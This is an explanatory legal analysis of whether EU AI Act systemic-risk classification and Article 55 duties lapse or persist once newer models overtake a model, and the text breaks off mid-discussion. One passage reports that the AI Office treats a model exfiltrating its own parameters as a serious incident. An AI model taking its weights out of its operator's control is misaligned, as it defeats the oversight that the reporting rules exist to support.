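# Do the EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties end when an AI model is no longer among the most advanced?

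## How a model comes under the systemic-risk rules, and the question the Act leaves open

The EU AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its articles concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the large, adaptable models, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, on which other companies build products. Any company that supplies such a model in the EU has some duties under this chapter. A company whose model is among the most advanced has several more, covering evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

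Whether a model is among the most advanced depends on the other models, and the leading ones change every few months. The Act has detailed rules on how a model comes under the systemic-risk duties but much less on how it stops being covered, and it has no express rule for the ordinary case in which newer models have surpassed it.

### The definitions

The broadest term is "general-purpose AI model". Article 3(63) of the consolidated Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines it as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before any release.

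That definition has no measurable threshold, so the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, set one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a rough test, a model meets the definition if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can produce text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic on a computer, and the total for a training run grows roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. The test has exceptions. For example, a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold but falls outside the definition, because it does only one narrow task.

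Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models. A model has them if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition does not list dangerous skills or set a minimum score. It also does not set a date for the comparison, which could be with the most advanced models when the model was trained, when it went on sale, or today.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's maker to the firms that build on it. Read literally, this definition means that a model without high-impact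 capabilities presents no systemic risk, even if it could help someone do considerable damage.

### Two routes into classification

The Act calls a model that carries the extra duties a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", shortened here to "classified model". The consolidated text of Article 51, published by the European Commission, gives two ways a model can qualify. It can have high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, benchmarks and indicators, or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model that does. A decision of this second kind about a particular model is called a designation.

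In practice, the capability route depends on training compute. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (the "compute presumption"). This is a hundred times the approximate threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or a fragment of one). By this estimate, a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations, so the presumption applies without any benchmark tests.

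Compute appeals to regulators because a company can calculate it in advance. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, requires the provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the market) to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The Commission interprets the second trigger strictly. Under its Guidelines, a provider should estimate the total compute before starting the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities, and should notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below it, the provider should keep counting throughout the model's life, since later training adds to the total. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it.

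The Commission can therefore learn of a model before it is usable. On the Commission's reading, the extra duties begin as soon as the model meets the condition and continue while the Commission considers any argument from the provider that the model should be exempt.

The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, and the Commission's examples include capability evaluation results, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Act sets up. It can also designate a model whose provider was required to notify the Commission but did not.

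When the duties begin depends on the kind of designation. According to the Guidelines, if a provider did not notify the Commission that its model met the condition, the duties apply from the date the model met it, and the provider may also be fined. If the Commission designates a model on the Annex XIII criteria, the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision.

The 10^25 figure can change. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

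### What the provider has to do

Some duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, whether or not the model is classified as posing systemic risk. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Providers must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

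A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights (the trained parameters) and other key information public, is exempt from the two documentation duties in Article 53. The exemption does not cover models classified as posing systemic risk, so the provider of such a model must meet those two duties as well as all those in Article 55.

Article 55 adds four duties for classified models. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces them in full, and in substance they are:

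- evaluating the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), in order to find and reduce systemic risks;
- assessing and mitigating possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- tracking and documenting serious incidents, and reporting them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
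- keeping the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

"Serious incident" covers a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In the Guidelines, the AI Office takes the view that the term also covers serious security breaches, such as the exfiltration of a model's parameters by an intruder or by the model itself.

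The Commission holds that a provider must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. Its Guidelines define the lifecycle as running from the start of the large pre-training run through later development, market availability and use. Further development by the same provider is part of the same lifecycle and does not produce a new model. The provider may combine ongoing measures with more thorough reviews at intervals and before key decisions, and the work should be proportionate to the risk. A provider with several generations of models in use must manage a lifecycle for each, so it matters when a classification ends.

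### The weight of the Guidelines and the Code

Much of what can be said about how Chapter V works in practice comes from two documents that are not law. One of them is the Guidelines, which the Commission issued on 18 July 2025. The Commission states in them that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but also that it will base its enforcement on them. A provider may read the Act differently, but it will probably have to defend its reading to the Commission, which can fine it.

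The other document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also of July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the duties of Article 55, and a provider that has signed the Code (a signatory) can cite its adherence to show compliance. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories keep to the Code, and may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets fines. A provider that has not signed must show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission expects such a provider to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that the provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

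Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies. Only European harmonised standards can do that, and only for the duties they cover. The Code is a stopgap until such standards exist. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". It also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by implementing act, a step that would have given the Code general validity across the EU. (The Guidelines still mention that power because they are a year older.) Any rule in the Code about ageing models is therefore evidence of what signatories have undertaken to do, which may differ from what Article 55 requires of every provider.

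### Dates, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission could decide whether a model was classified but could not enforce the duties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, providers sent in information during that year, and the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them about their risk practices. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code.

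The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to mitigate risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office says that it still prefers dialogue and that the powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

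The AI Office soon used the mildest of these powers. On 24 August 2026 it sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer who acts as representative for general-purpose AI providers, so he saw the process from the companies' side. Providers of classified models received additional questions about Article 55. The questions a company must answer therefore now depend partly on whether it still counts as the provider of a classified model.

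The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those powers did. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone the rules for models. It amended Articles 50 and 56 and left Articles 51 to 55, including the rules on leaving the classification, as they were in 2024. Its changes to the definitions in Article 3 concern safety components and company sizes, so the definitions of general-purpose AI models, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk keep their original wording.

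### Overtaken, no longer classified, retired

Several things can happen to a model as it ages, and it is easy to run them together.

Newer models may overtake an older one, so that its capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced. This change in the state of the technology has no official date, and Article 52 does not require the provider to notify anyone when it happens.

The model may lose its classification, which is a legal event. The Commission can remove the classification by decision, for example after reassessing a designation at the provider's request. It is harder to say whether the model can also lose it without any decision.

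The provider may also retire the model, meaning that it stops making the model available on the market. That is usually a commercial choice, and it need not coincide with either of the other two. A company might withdraw a model a week after launch because of a security scare, even though nothing on the market surpasses it. Another might keep selling a cheap model for years after better ones have appeared, because customers have built products on it.

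OpenAI's o3 is a clear example of a model that others have overtaken. In July 2025 the chairs who led the drafting of the Code named it among the most advanced models. Two months earlier, François Chollet and colleagues had reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same test, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind it. One benchmark does not fully measure capability, but a gap this large makes it hard to argue that o3 still matches the leading models. The scores do not show whether OpenAI still offers o3, and they do not by themselves settle its legal status.

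If training o3 took more than 10^25 operations, then, leaving aside the transition for models of its age, the compute presumption applied to it. On the face of Article 51(2) it still does, because a total of past computation never goes down. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and o3 no longer matches those, which suggests that it should no longer qualify. The Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to change over time, but it wrote that about how it assesses a model at the time of notification, when the model is first coming under the rules.

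The Act can be read in two ways. On the lapse reading, a model like o3 automatically stops being classified once newer models have overtaken it, and its provider's duties under Article 55 end too. On the persistence reading, also called the ratchet reading, a classified model stays classified until a decision or a change in the law ends its classification. Chapter V does not expressly settle which reading is correct. It gives a provider two weeks to report that a model has met the condition for classification, but sets no procedure for reporting that a model no longer meets it. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of classified models and keep it up to date, but does not specify when a model should be removed.

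## Decisions that can end a model's classification

The Act gives the Commission three express powers that can take a model out of the systemic-risk class. It can accept a provider's argument that the model does not belong there, lift a designation, or raise the compute threshold for all models. A provider might also hope to end its duties by having its model deleted from the list of classified models that the Commission must publish. Only the power to lift a designation suits a model that at first belonged in the class but that newer models have since overtaken, and this power does not cover models classified through the compute presumption.

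### Arguments sent with the notification

When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue in the same submission against classifying the model as one with systemic risk. Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the arguments do not meet this standard, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject them. Providers submit the notification and arguments through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which accompanies the Guidelines themselves.

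The European Commission recognises two arguments that a provider can make. The first is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute used to train it. This is enough on its own, since the Act ties systemic risk to those capabilities. The second is that the model has these capabilities but still presents no systemic risk. The Guidelines give no example of a model for which the second argument would work, and it is hard to think of one, because the model would have to be as capable as the best in the world yet have little reach and little foreseeable potential for harm. In practice, disputes will therefore nearly always be about capabilities.

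Read literally, Article 52(2) is available only to providers whose models have high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a), so a provider could never use it to argue that its model lacks them. The Commission's reading avoids that result. It also fits better with Article 51(2), which would hardly be a presumption if nobody could rebut it.

The provider has to supply the evidence. The European Commission wants whatever the provider knows at the time of notification about the model's current and future abilities, including benchmark results. If training is unfinished, the results can be forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs to larger ones. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and training techniques, the tools it will probably use and how much text it can take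 in at once. It then checks whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The word "manifestly" suggests that a close case goes against the provider.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a commentary on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes the criteria as qualitative and discretionary. It adds that a provider will struggle to prove that emergent properties (abilities that appear without anyone having trained for them) will not show up in the finished model. That seems right for a company halfway through training a frontier model. It is less convincing for a company that has used a great deal of compute on a mediocre model, because that company can present benchmark scores well below the leaders', and the Guidelines treat a lack of high-impact capabilities as enough. The Commission's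 discretion lies mostly in deciding how many models count as "the most advanced" and how far behind them a model has to be, which the Guidelines do not specify.

The date of the comparison matters more for older models. The European Commission assesses whether the model is among the most advanced *at the time of notification*. It will consider benchmark scores, other evidence of capability, and the training compute, including how far it exceeds the threshold.

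A provider may have to notify the Commission well before its model is finished, in which case the comparison can be between a forecast of the finished model's capabilities and the capabilities of models that exist today. A model that will match today's leaders when it comes out in eight months seems to count as one of the most advanced, even though it will probably be behind by then.

Suppose a company notified the Commission in autumn 2025 of a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and was as good as any available. In December 2026, another company notifies the Commission of a model with the same training compute and benchmark scores. The second company can argue that its model is nowhere near the frontier because other models have improved over the past year, and it has a reasonable chance of success. The first company could now make the same argument, but it has no new notification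 to attach it to, and the argument would have been false when it notified its own model in 2025.

A provider could write to the Commission now. The European Commission's published answers to frequent questions leave some room for this. Under those answers, the Commission may consider information that a provider submits after the notification, once it becomes available. Its decision may also reflect uncertainties in the evidence and set conditions for a future reassessment. This clearly helps a provider that notified before its model was finished and later has actual benchmark results. It is doubtful whether it helps a provider whose model was at the frontier and has fallen behind, because the new information is about other companies' models.

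Still, Article 52 does not forbid the Commission from reassessing a model's classification. A provider that expects its model to soon fall behind the most advanced ones could ask for suitable conditions in the original decision. But if the provider sent no arguments with its notification, there may be no decision to include them in.

Safety measures, whether existing or planned, are not grounds for ending a model's classification. Classification depends on the risk the model would present without them. In the European Commission's view, a model with good mitigations still presents systemic risk, perhaps at an acceptable level, and the provider has to keep assessing it. The provider can count the measures towards its duty to mitigate under Article 55. The rule makes sense because otherwise the best-protected models would leave the regime that checks whether their protection works.

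The duties continue while the European Commission considers the provider's arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for an answer. Before rejecting them, the Commission has committed to send the provider a draft of the decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. It gives reasons for its decision either way. A rejection confirms that the duties have applied to the provider since the model met the condition.

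The model leaves the class only when the Commission informs the provider of its acceptance. A provider that notified the Commission in March and hears of the acceptance in September had duties under Article 55 for those six months. On the Commission's reading, the acceptance does not excuse any failure to meet them.

The Commission treats the presumption of high-impact capabilities as effective until it decides otherwise. If it later accepts that a model never had those capabilities, the provider could argue that the extra duties never applied, because the model never met the condition in Article 51(1)(a). A court might disagree with the Commission's approach, but for now even a provider confident in its arguments would be unwise to assume that the duties don't apply before the Commission decides.

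The Commission can also turn an acceptance into a rejection after a new notification from the provider. The acceptance decision will require this notification if the facts behind the decision change substantially, if the provider learns that they will, or if the original information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Further training that makes the model much more capable would be a clear example of a substantial change, since the Commission regards later development by the same provider as part of the same model. Separately, the Commission can designate the model on the Annex XIII criteria, for instance because it has gained a very large number of users. Newer releases by competitors do not put the acceptance at risk, since they only leave the model further behind.

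### Reassessment of a designation

Article 52(5) comes closest to dealing with a model whose circumstances have changed. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once at least six months have passed since the decision. The provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission has to take the request into account but may decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

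The arrival of better models would be a new reason of this kind, but it might not be enough, because the test is whether the model still presents systemic risks on the Annex XIII criteria, which include the number of users as well as capability. A cheap model can keep gaining users after it loses its lead in capability. Neither Article 52(5) nor the Guidelines specify when a successful reassessment takes effect. By analogy with an acceptance, it would take effect when the Commission informs the provider.

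The European Commission reads Article 52(5), in line with its text, as allowing reassessment only of designations under Article 52(4), which are based on Annex XIII. This reading excludes every provider that notified its model under the compute presumption, as the Act requires, because the Commission never designated those models.

It also leaves out providers that should have notified and did not. The Commission can designate their models too, but under Article 52(1). According to the recital reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 113*, this power covers models that were previously unknown as well as those whose provider failed to notify. Recital 111, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, has broader wording on reassessment and refers to designated models without limiting how they were designated. A provider in this position could cite it, but in EU law a recital can help to interpret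 an article and cannot override its wording.

A company whose smaller model the Commission singled out can ask for a review every six months, while a company that notified on time has no express right to a later review. It is hard to see a policy reason for this difference. Concealing a model might justify giving a company fewer rights, but companies that notified on time also lack this one. Perhaps the legislators expected the Commission to keep moving the threshold and thought this would deal with older models.

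The European Commission's filing arrangements have the same gap. Its page for providers lists the documents they submit through EU SEND, including notifications, requests under Article 52(5) and reports of serious incidents. The page has no entry for a provider that correctly notified its model and now wants the classification to end.

### A change to the compute threshold

The Commission can change the threshold for every model by delegated act. Under Article 51(3), in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission "shall adopt" such acts, whereas the Guidelines describe the Commission as empowered to adopt them. The difference may matter little, because the Commission first judges whether a change is necessary. Providers have no procedure for requesting a change. Once the Commission has adopted an act, Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the Council three months to object,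 and either can extend the period by another three.

The power follows from the aim of the rules. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributes systemic risks to the most advanced models "at any given point in time" or to models with an equivalent impact. A fixed threshold for training operations cannot identify the most advanced models for long.

If the threshold rose tenfold to 10^26 operations, the 2025 model's training compute of 3 × 10^25 operations would be 30% of the threshold instead of three times the threshold. The model would then lose the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities.

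Raising the training-compute threshold above the amount used to train a model would not by itself end the model's classification. The condition in Article 51(1)(a) is that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the presumption based on compute is only one way to establish this. A higher threshold would remove that presumption without changing the condition, so a model that still matched the most advanced models on benchmarks would stay classified.

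If the 2025 model has fallen behind, its status depends on whether classification lasts only while a model meets the condition or continues afterwards. The European Commission writes that a model is classified "from the moment" when it meets a condition, which fits both readings. If classification lasts only while the condition is met, the model drops out, and the Commission would have to designate it on the Annex XIII criteria to bring it back. If classification continues, the model keeps the status it acquired under the 2025 rules, and a new threshold does not remove it unless the delegated act provides for that.

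In practice the provider would probably be safe. The European Commission does not expect providers of models below 10^25 operations to notify it or to comply with the safety and security duties, unless it has designated the model. After an amendment, that statement would presumably use the new figure. It would also be strange for the AI Office to pursue the provider of the 2025 model but not the provider of an identical model from 2027. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112 Notification of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* gives the provider some further support, because it applies the presumption to a model that meets the "applicable threshold", which after an amendment most naturally means the new one.

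None of this is a rule for models that were once above the threshold and are now below it. The Commission could settle this with a short transitional provision in the delegated act. Without one, a provider would want written confirmation from the AI Office before stopping its Article 55 work.

Amending the general compute threshold would help some providers less than others. If the Commission has already rejected a provider's arguments, the classification rests on an individual decision, which the amendment does not expressly withdraw. A designation based on Annex XIII would remain in place because it does not depend on the compute presumption. The provider could at most cite the new threshold as a reason for reassessment.

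Article 51(3) also allows the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators. According to the Commission, only two events currently trigger a notification: a model's training compute crosses the threshold, or someone makes a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. For models that have been overtaken, a benchmark could be more useful than a higher compute threshold, because a model's score relative to the leading models can fall over time, while its training compute cannot. The Commission would still have to require that the comparison be repeated after the notification.

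The Commission has been considering a new threshold for more than a year. In July 2025 Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that the Commission would brief member states on its plans at a meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision along with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider simplification of EU digital law. In October the European Commission (2025) presented six reports by outside experts, including one on training-compute thresholds.

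An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to the criteria for designating a model, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months.

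There is no sign that the Commission had formally proposed or adopted an act changing the compute threshold by early December 2026, and the July consolidated version of the AI Act still has the original figure of 10^25 operations. Because of the period for objections, an act adopted in December would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest. The compute presumption therefore still applies to new models at 10^25 operations, and no older model has yet left the systemic-risk class through a change in the threshold.

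### The public list

Chapter V does not make the duties depend on whether a model appears on the list under Article 52(6). In the European Commission's reading, a model is classified when it meets one of the two conditions in Article 51(1), whether or not it has been listed anywhere. An up-to-date list would presumably leave out models that are no longer classified, but deletion would only record that the classification had ended for another reason.

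Deletion from the list could still help a provider as evidence of the Commission's view. If the Commission removed a model and later tried to fine its provider for not following Article 55 in the meantime, the provider could argue strongly that this was unfair. A model's mere absence from the list would be weaker evidence, because the Commission may have omitted it to protect trade secrets or other confidential information, which it must respect under Article 52(6).

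The Commission does not appear to have published a list of classified models yet. Its page for providers has neither a list nor a link to one. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its press release on the start of enforcement, does not mention one, though it does mention a list of more than 180 organisations that signed a separate code on AI-generated content and describes tools for complaints and whistleblowers. The Commission's explanation of what changed when it gained its enforcement powers does not mention a list of classified models either.

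The AI Office must have some working record of which providers have classified models, because the additional questions that Mätzler describes went to those providers. Outsiders cannot consult that record, so a company that has built a product on an older model has no official place to look up whether its supplier still has duties under Article 55.

### Which exits are open to which models

The ways a provider can end its model's classification depend on how the model was classified. The table leaves out removal from the public list, which does not end a classification by itself.

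| Type of model | Arguments under Article 52(2) | Reassessment under Article 52(5) | Higher compute threshold under Article 51(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider is notifying it now under the compute presumption | Available; an acceptance takes effect when the Commission informs the provider | Not available | Ends the presumption if the model is below the new threshold; effect on classification unsettled |
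| The provider notified it earlier without arguments, and newer models have since overtaken it | No clear route, though the Commission may consider later information | Not available | Ends the presumption if the model is below the new threshold; effect on classification unsettled |
| The Commission rejected the provider's arguments | Only if the Commission agrees to look again, for example under conditions in its decision | Not available | Ends the presumption if the model is below the new threshold, but does not expressly withdraw the rejection |
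| The Commission designated it under Article 52(1) because the provider had not notified it | Doubtful, since the arguments have to accompany a notification | Not available | Does not expressly withdraw the designation; effect unsettled |
| The Commission designated it under Article 52(4) on the Annex XIII criteria | Not available | Available after six months, with new reasons | No direct effect, but possibly a new reason for reassessment |

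## Whether classification ends by itself when a model is overtaken

A provider that notified the Commission of its model under the compute presumption in 2025, and sent no arguments against classification, has no clear procedure for asking the Commission to end the classification now that newer models have overtaken its own. The provider does not need such a procedure if the classification ends by itself.

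The Guidelines do not cover this case, and no EU court appears to have ruled on it, so the answer depends on ordinary legal interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on a different part of the rules, describes the usual method. An interpreter considers first the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding provisions and related law, and then the purpose. Interpreters also take into account two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, under which courts prefer a reading that lets a rule achieve its purpose.

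### The argument that classification lapses

Article 51(1) is in the present tense. A model "shall be classified" as having systemic risk "if it meets" a condition, and the condition that matters for most models is that it "has high impact capabilities". The legislature could have written "once it has met" if it had wanted the status to be permanent.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model can stop meeting the condition for classification even if the model hasn't changed. On the lapse reading, its classification then ends without an official decision, and the Article 55 duties end the same day.

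The Commission's statements give this some support. In paragraph 38 of the Guidelines, the Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". Its *General FAQ*, which dates from the time of the Code's first draft, goes further. It says that a model is classified if it is among the most advanced "at that point in time", and that the set of classified models may change as the state of the art changes and as society adapts to more advanced models.

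The FAQ is better evidence for the lapse reading than paragraph 38, because it concerns which models count, whereas paragraph 38 concerns only the level. It also gives a reason to stop counting older models, which is that people may have learned to cope with what those models can do. But neither statement shows that classification ends by itself. The changes the FAQ describes may be ones that the Commission makes by amendment, since the FAQ goes on to describe the Commission's power to update the compute threshold so that it keeps singling out the most advanced models. Paragraph 38 concerns only how the Commission judges a model at the time of notification, so the standard could rise for newer models without ending the classification of older ones.

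The recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of the Act, support the same conclusion but don't settle it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". If unusual capability is the reason for the duties, that reason weakens once the capability becomes ordinary. The recital also notes that a model's full capabilities may become clearer after its release, which suggests that the question should stay open after notification. But the drafters were presumably thinking of models that prove more capable than expected, not models that fall behind.

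Few legal writers have taken a side on whether classification ends by itself. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) do so most clearly, in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They write that new models cause earlier frontier systems to "lose their systemic risk classification" even though those systems' risks and uses have not changed. They call this the "moving target problem" and regard it as a defect in the Act.

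Hacker and colleagues treat the lapse reading as a plain consequence of the definition and do not argue for it against the alternatives. They are mainly criticizing the link between systemic risk and the most advanced models, and they do not discuss whether the procedures in Article 52 count against the lapse reading. The three scholars dislike the result but still read the Act as producing it, which is some evidence that the reading is natural, though it would not carry much weight in court.

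Hacker and colleagues also argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification, and that a model must present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. This gives the lapse reading more support, because classification would then depend on both the model's relative capability and its risk, and either could change. The Commission too treats capability and risk as separate questions, but it would not exempt the model with near-perfect guardrails that Hacker and colleagues give as an example, because it disregards mitigations.

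### The argument that classification persists

No one seems to have argued in print that a model does not automatically lose its classification when it is overtaken, but the argument is not hard to make, and much of the material for it comes from the Commission.

Under paragraph 27 of the Guidelines, a model is classified, and its provider must comply, "from the moment" the model meets a condition. The paragraph gives no end point. The Commission does specify when the duties end for a provider whose arguments it accepts, namely when the provider learns of the acceptance. This suggests that the duties continue without such a decision, but the inference is not strong, because a rule about when something starts often leaves its end to other rules.

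The Guidelines' treatment of accepted arguments supports the persistence reading more than paragraph 27 does. When the European Commission accepts an argument that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, the model may never have had them. Yet the Guidelines describe it as "no longer" classified only from the date of acceptance. So in the Commission's view, a model can be classified for months without having the capabilities that define the class. If lacking them from the start does not end the classification automatically, it is hard to see why losing them later would.

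A model can remain classified after it is overtaken because the compute presumption depends on the compute used to train it, which never goes down. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, favours continued classification even more. Under the recital, a model that meets the threshold is presumed to *be* a model with systemic risk, whereas Article 51(2) presumes only that it has high-impact capabilities. The article prevails where the two differ.

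The compute-based presumption stands until the provider rebuts it, even if it is weak. Supporters of the lapse reading can argue that compute is only evidence of capability, and that it becomes less reliable over time. Recital 111 ties the original compute figure to the state of the art when the Act entered into force, in August 2024. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, that many models had probably passed the threshold, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute. The presumption therefore now covers models that are not at the frontier and excludes some that are.

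The persistence reading also relies on the word "lifecycle". Under recital 114, providers should take appropriate measures along a model's entire lifecycle, and under recital 115 they should do the same for cybersecurity "if appropriate". The Commission takes the lifecycle to include market availability and use, so a model that customers still use is still within its lifecycle, even if every competitor has surpassed it. If the duties cover the whole lifecycle, they cannot end just because other companies have released more advanced models.

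I don't think this works.

The lifecycle duties apply to providers of classified models, so they set how long the duties last while a model is classified but don't determine when classification ends. The Commission's own rules confirm this, because the Article 55 duties end when a provider obtains an exemption for a model, even though the model is still in its lifecycle.

A last textual argument concerns the word "recorded" in Article 3(64), which refers to capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". If the word covers historical records, a model that matched the leading models of 2025 has high-impact capabilities permanently, because it still matches what testers recorded in them. But "recorded" can just as easily mean "measured", in which case the comparison is with what current tests show in the current leading models.

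The historical sense would also cover too many models. The definition describes capabilities, not particular models, so the same level has to apply to old and new models. If matching the 2025 leaders were enough, every mid-range model released in 2027 would also have high-impact capabilities, and the level would be fixed, which contradicts paragraph 38. The definition therefore does not support the persistence reading, which has to rest on procedure instead.

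### What the missing exit proves

The procedural argument is that models remain classified unless the Act provides a way to end their classification, which it does only for some models. Article 52(5) shows that the legislators considered change over time, since it provides for reassessing whether a designated model "can still be considered" to present systemic risks. On this argument, it would be odd if a designated model needed a formal review to lose its classification while a model classified for its capabilities, which is probably more powerful, could lose it without any announcement.

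The legislators may have seen no need for a procedure to end classification under Article 51(1)(a), because that classification begins automatically when a model meets the condition and can also end automatically. Designation is different because it begins with a Commission decision, which normally stands until the Commission withdraws it.

The silence may also be an oversight. When the Act passed, only a handful of models met the threshold, and the negotiators had little experience of what happens to such a model two years later.

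The drafting history neither confirms nor refutes this. Algolia's *Article 52a*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement, contains the forerunner of Article 51, with the same present-tense test, 10^25 figure and instruction to keep the thresholds at the state of the art. *Article 52a* (2024) gives, in nearly identical wording, the opening of the version that Coreper I, a committee of the member states' deputy ambassadors, endorsed on 2 February 2024. In the final text, "criteria" became "conditions", and the designation route gained a reference to Annex XIII. The notification article, in Algolia's *Title VIIIA General Purpose AI Models*, already had the two-week deadline for reporting that a model qualifies.

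None of these provisions mentions a model that has fallen behind. The drafts show no sign that the negotiators wrote an exit for such models and then deleted it, which would have made the persistence reading much stronger, or that an earlier version described classification as temporary, which would have done the same for the lapse reading. The changes in wording between drafts seem to be editorial.

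### Positions in between

Two positions lie between the view that a classification can end unnoticed and the view that only the Act's express exits can end it. They fit parts of the text that the main readings explain poorly.

The first can be called the decision reading. Under it, being overtaken is a valid reason to end a classification, but the classification lasts until the Commission acts on that reason. By contrast, under a strict version of the persistence reading, being overtaken makes no difference unless the Act allows a classification to end on that ground, and the Act does not allow this for a model notified because of its training compute. Under the decision reading, the provider of such a model could ask the Commission to recognise that the model has fallen behind, and could presumably challenge an unreasonable refusal in court.

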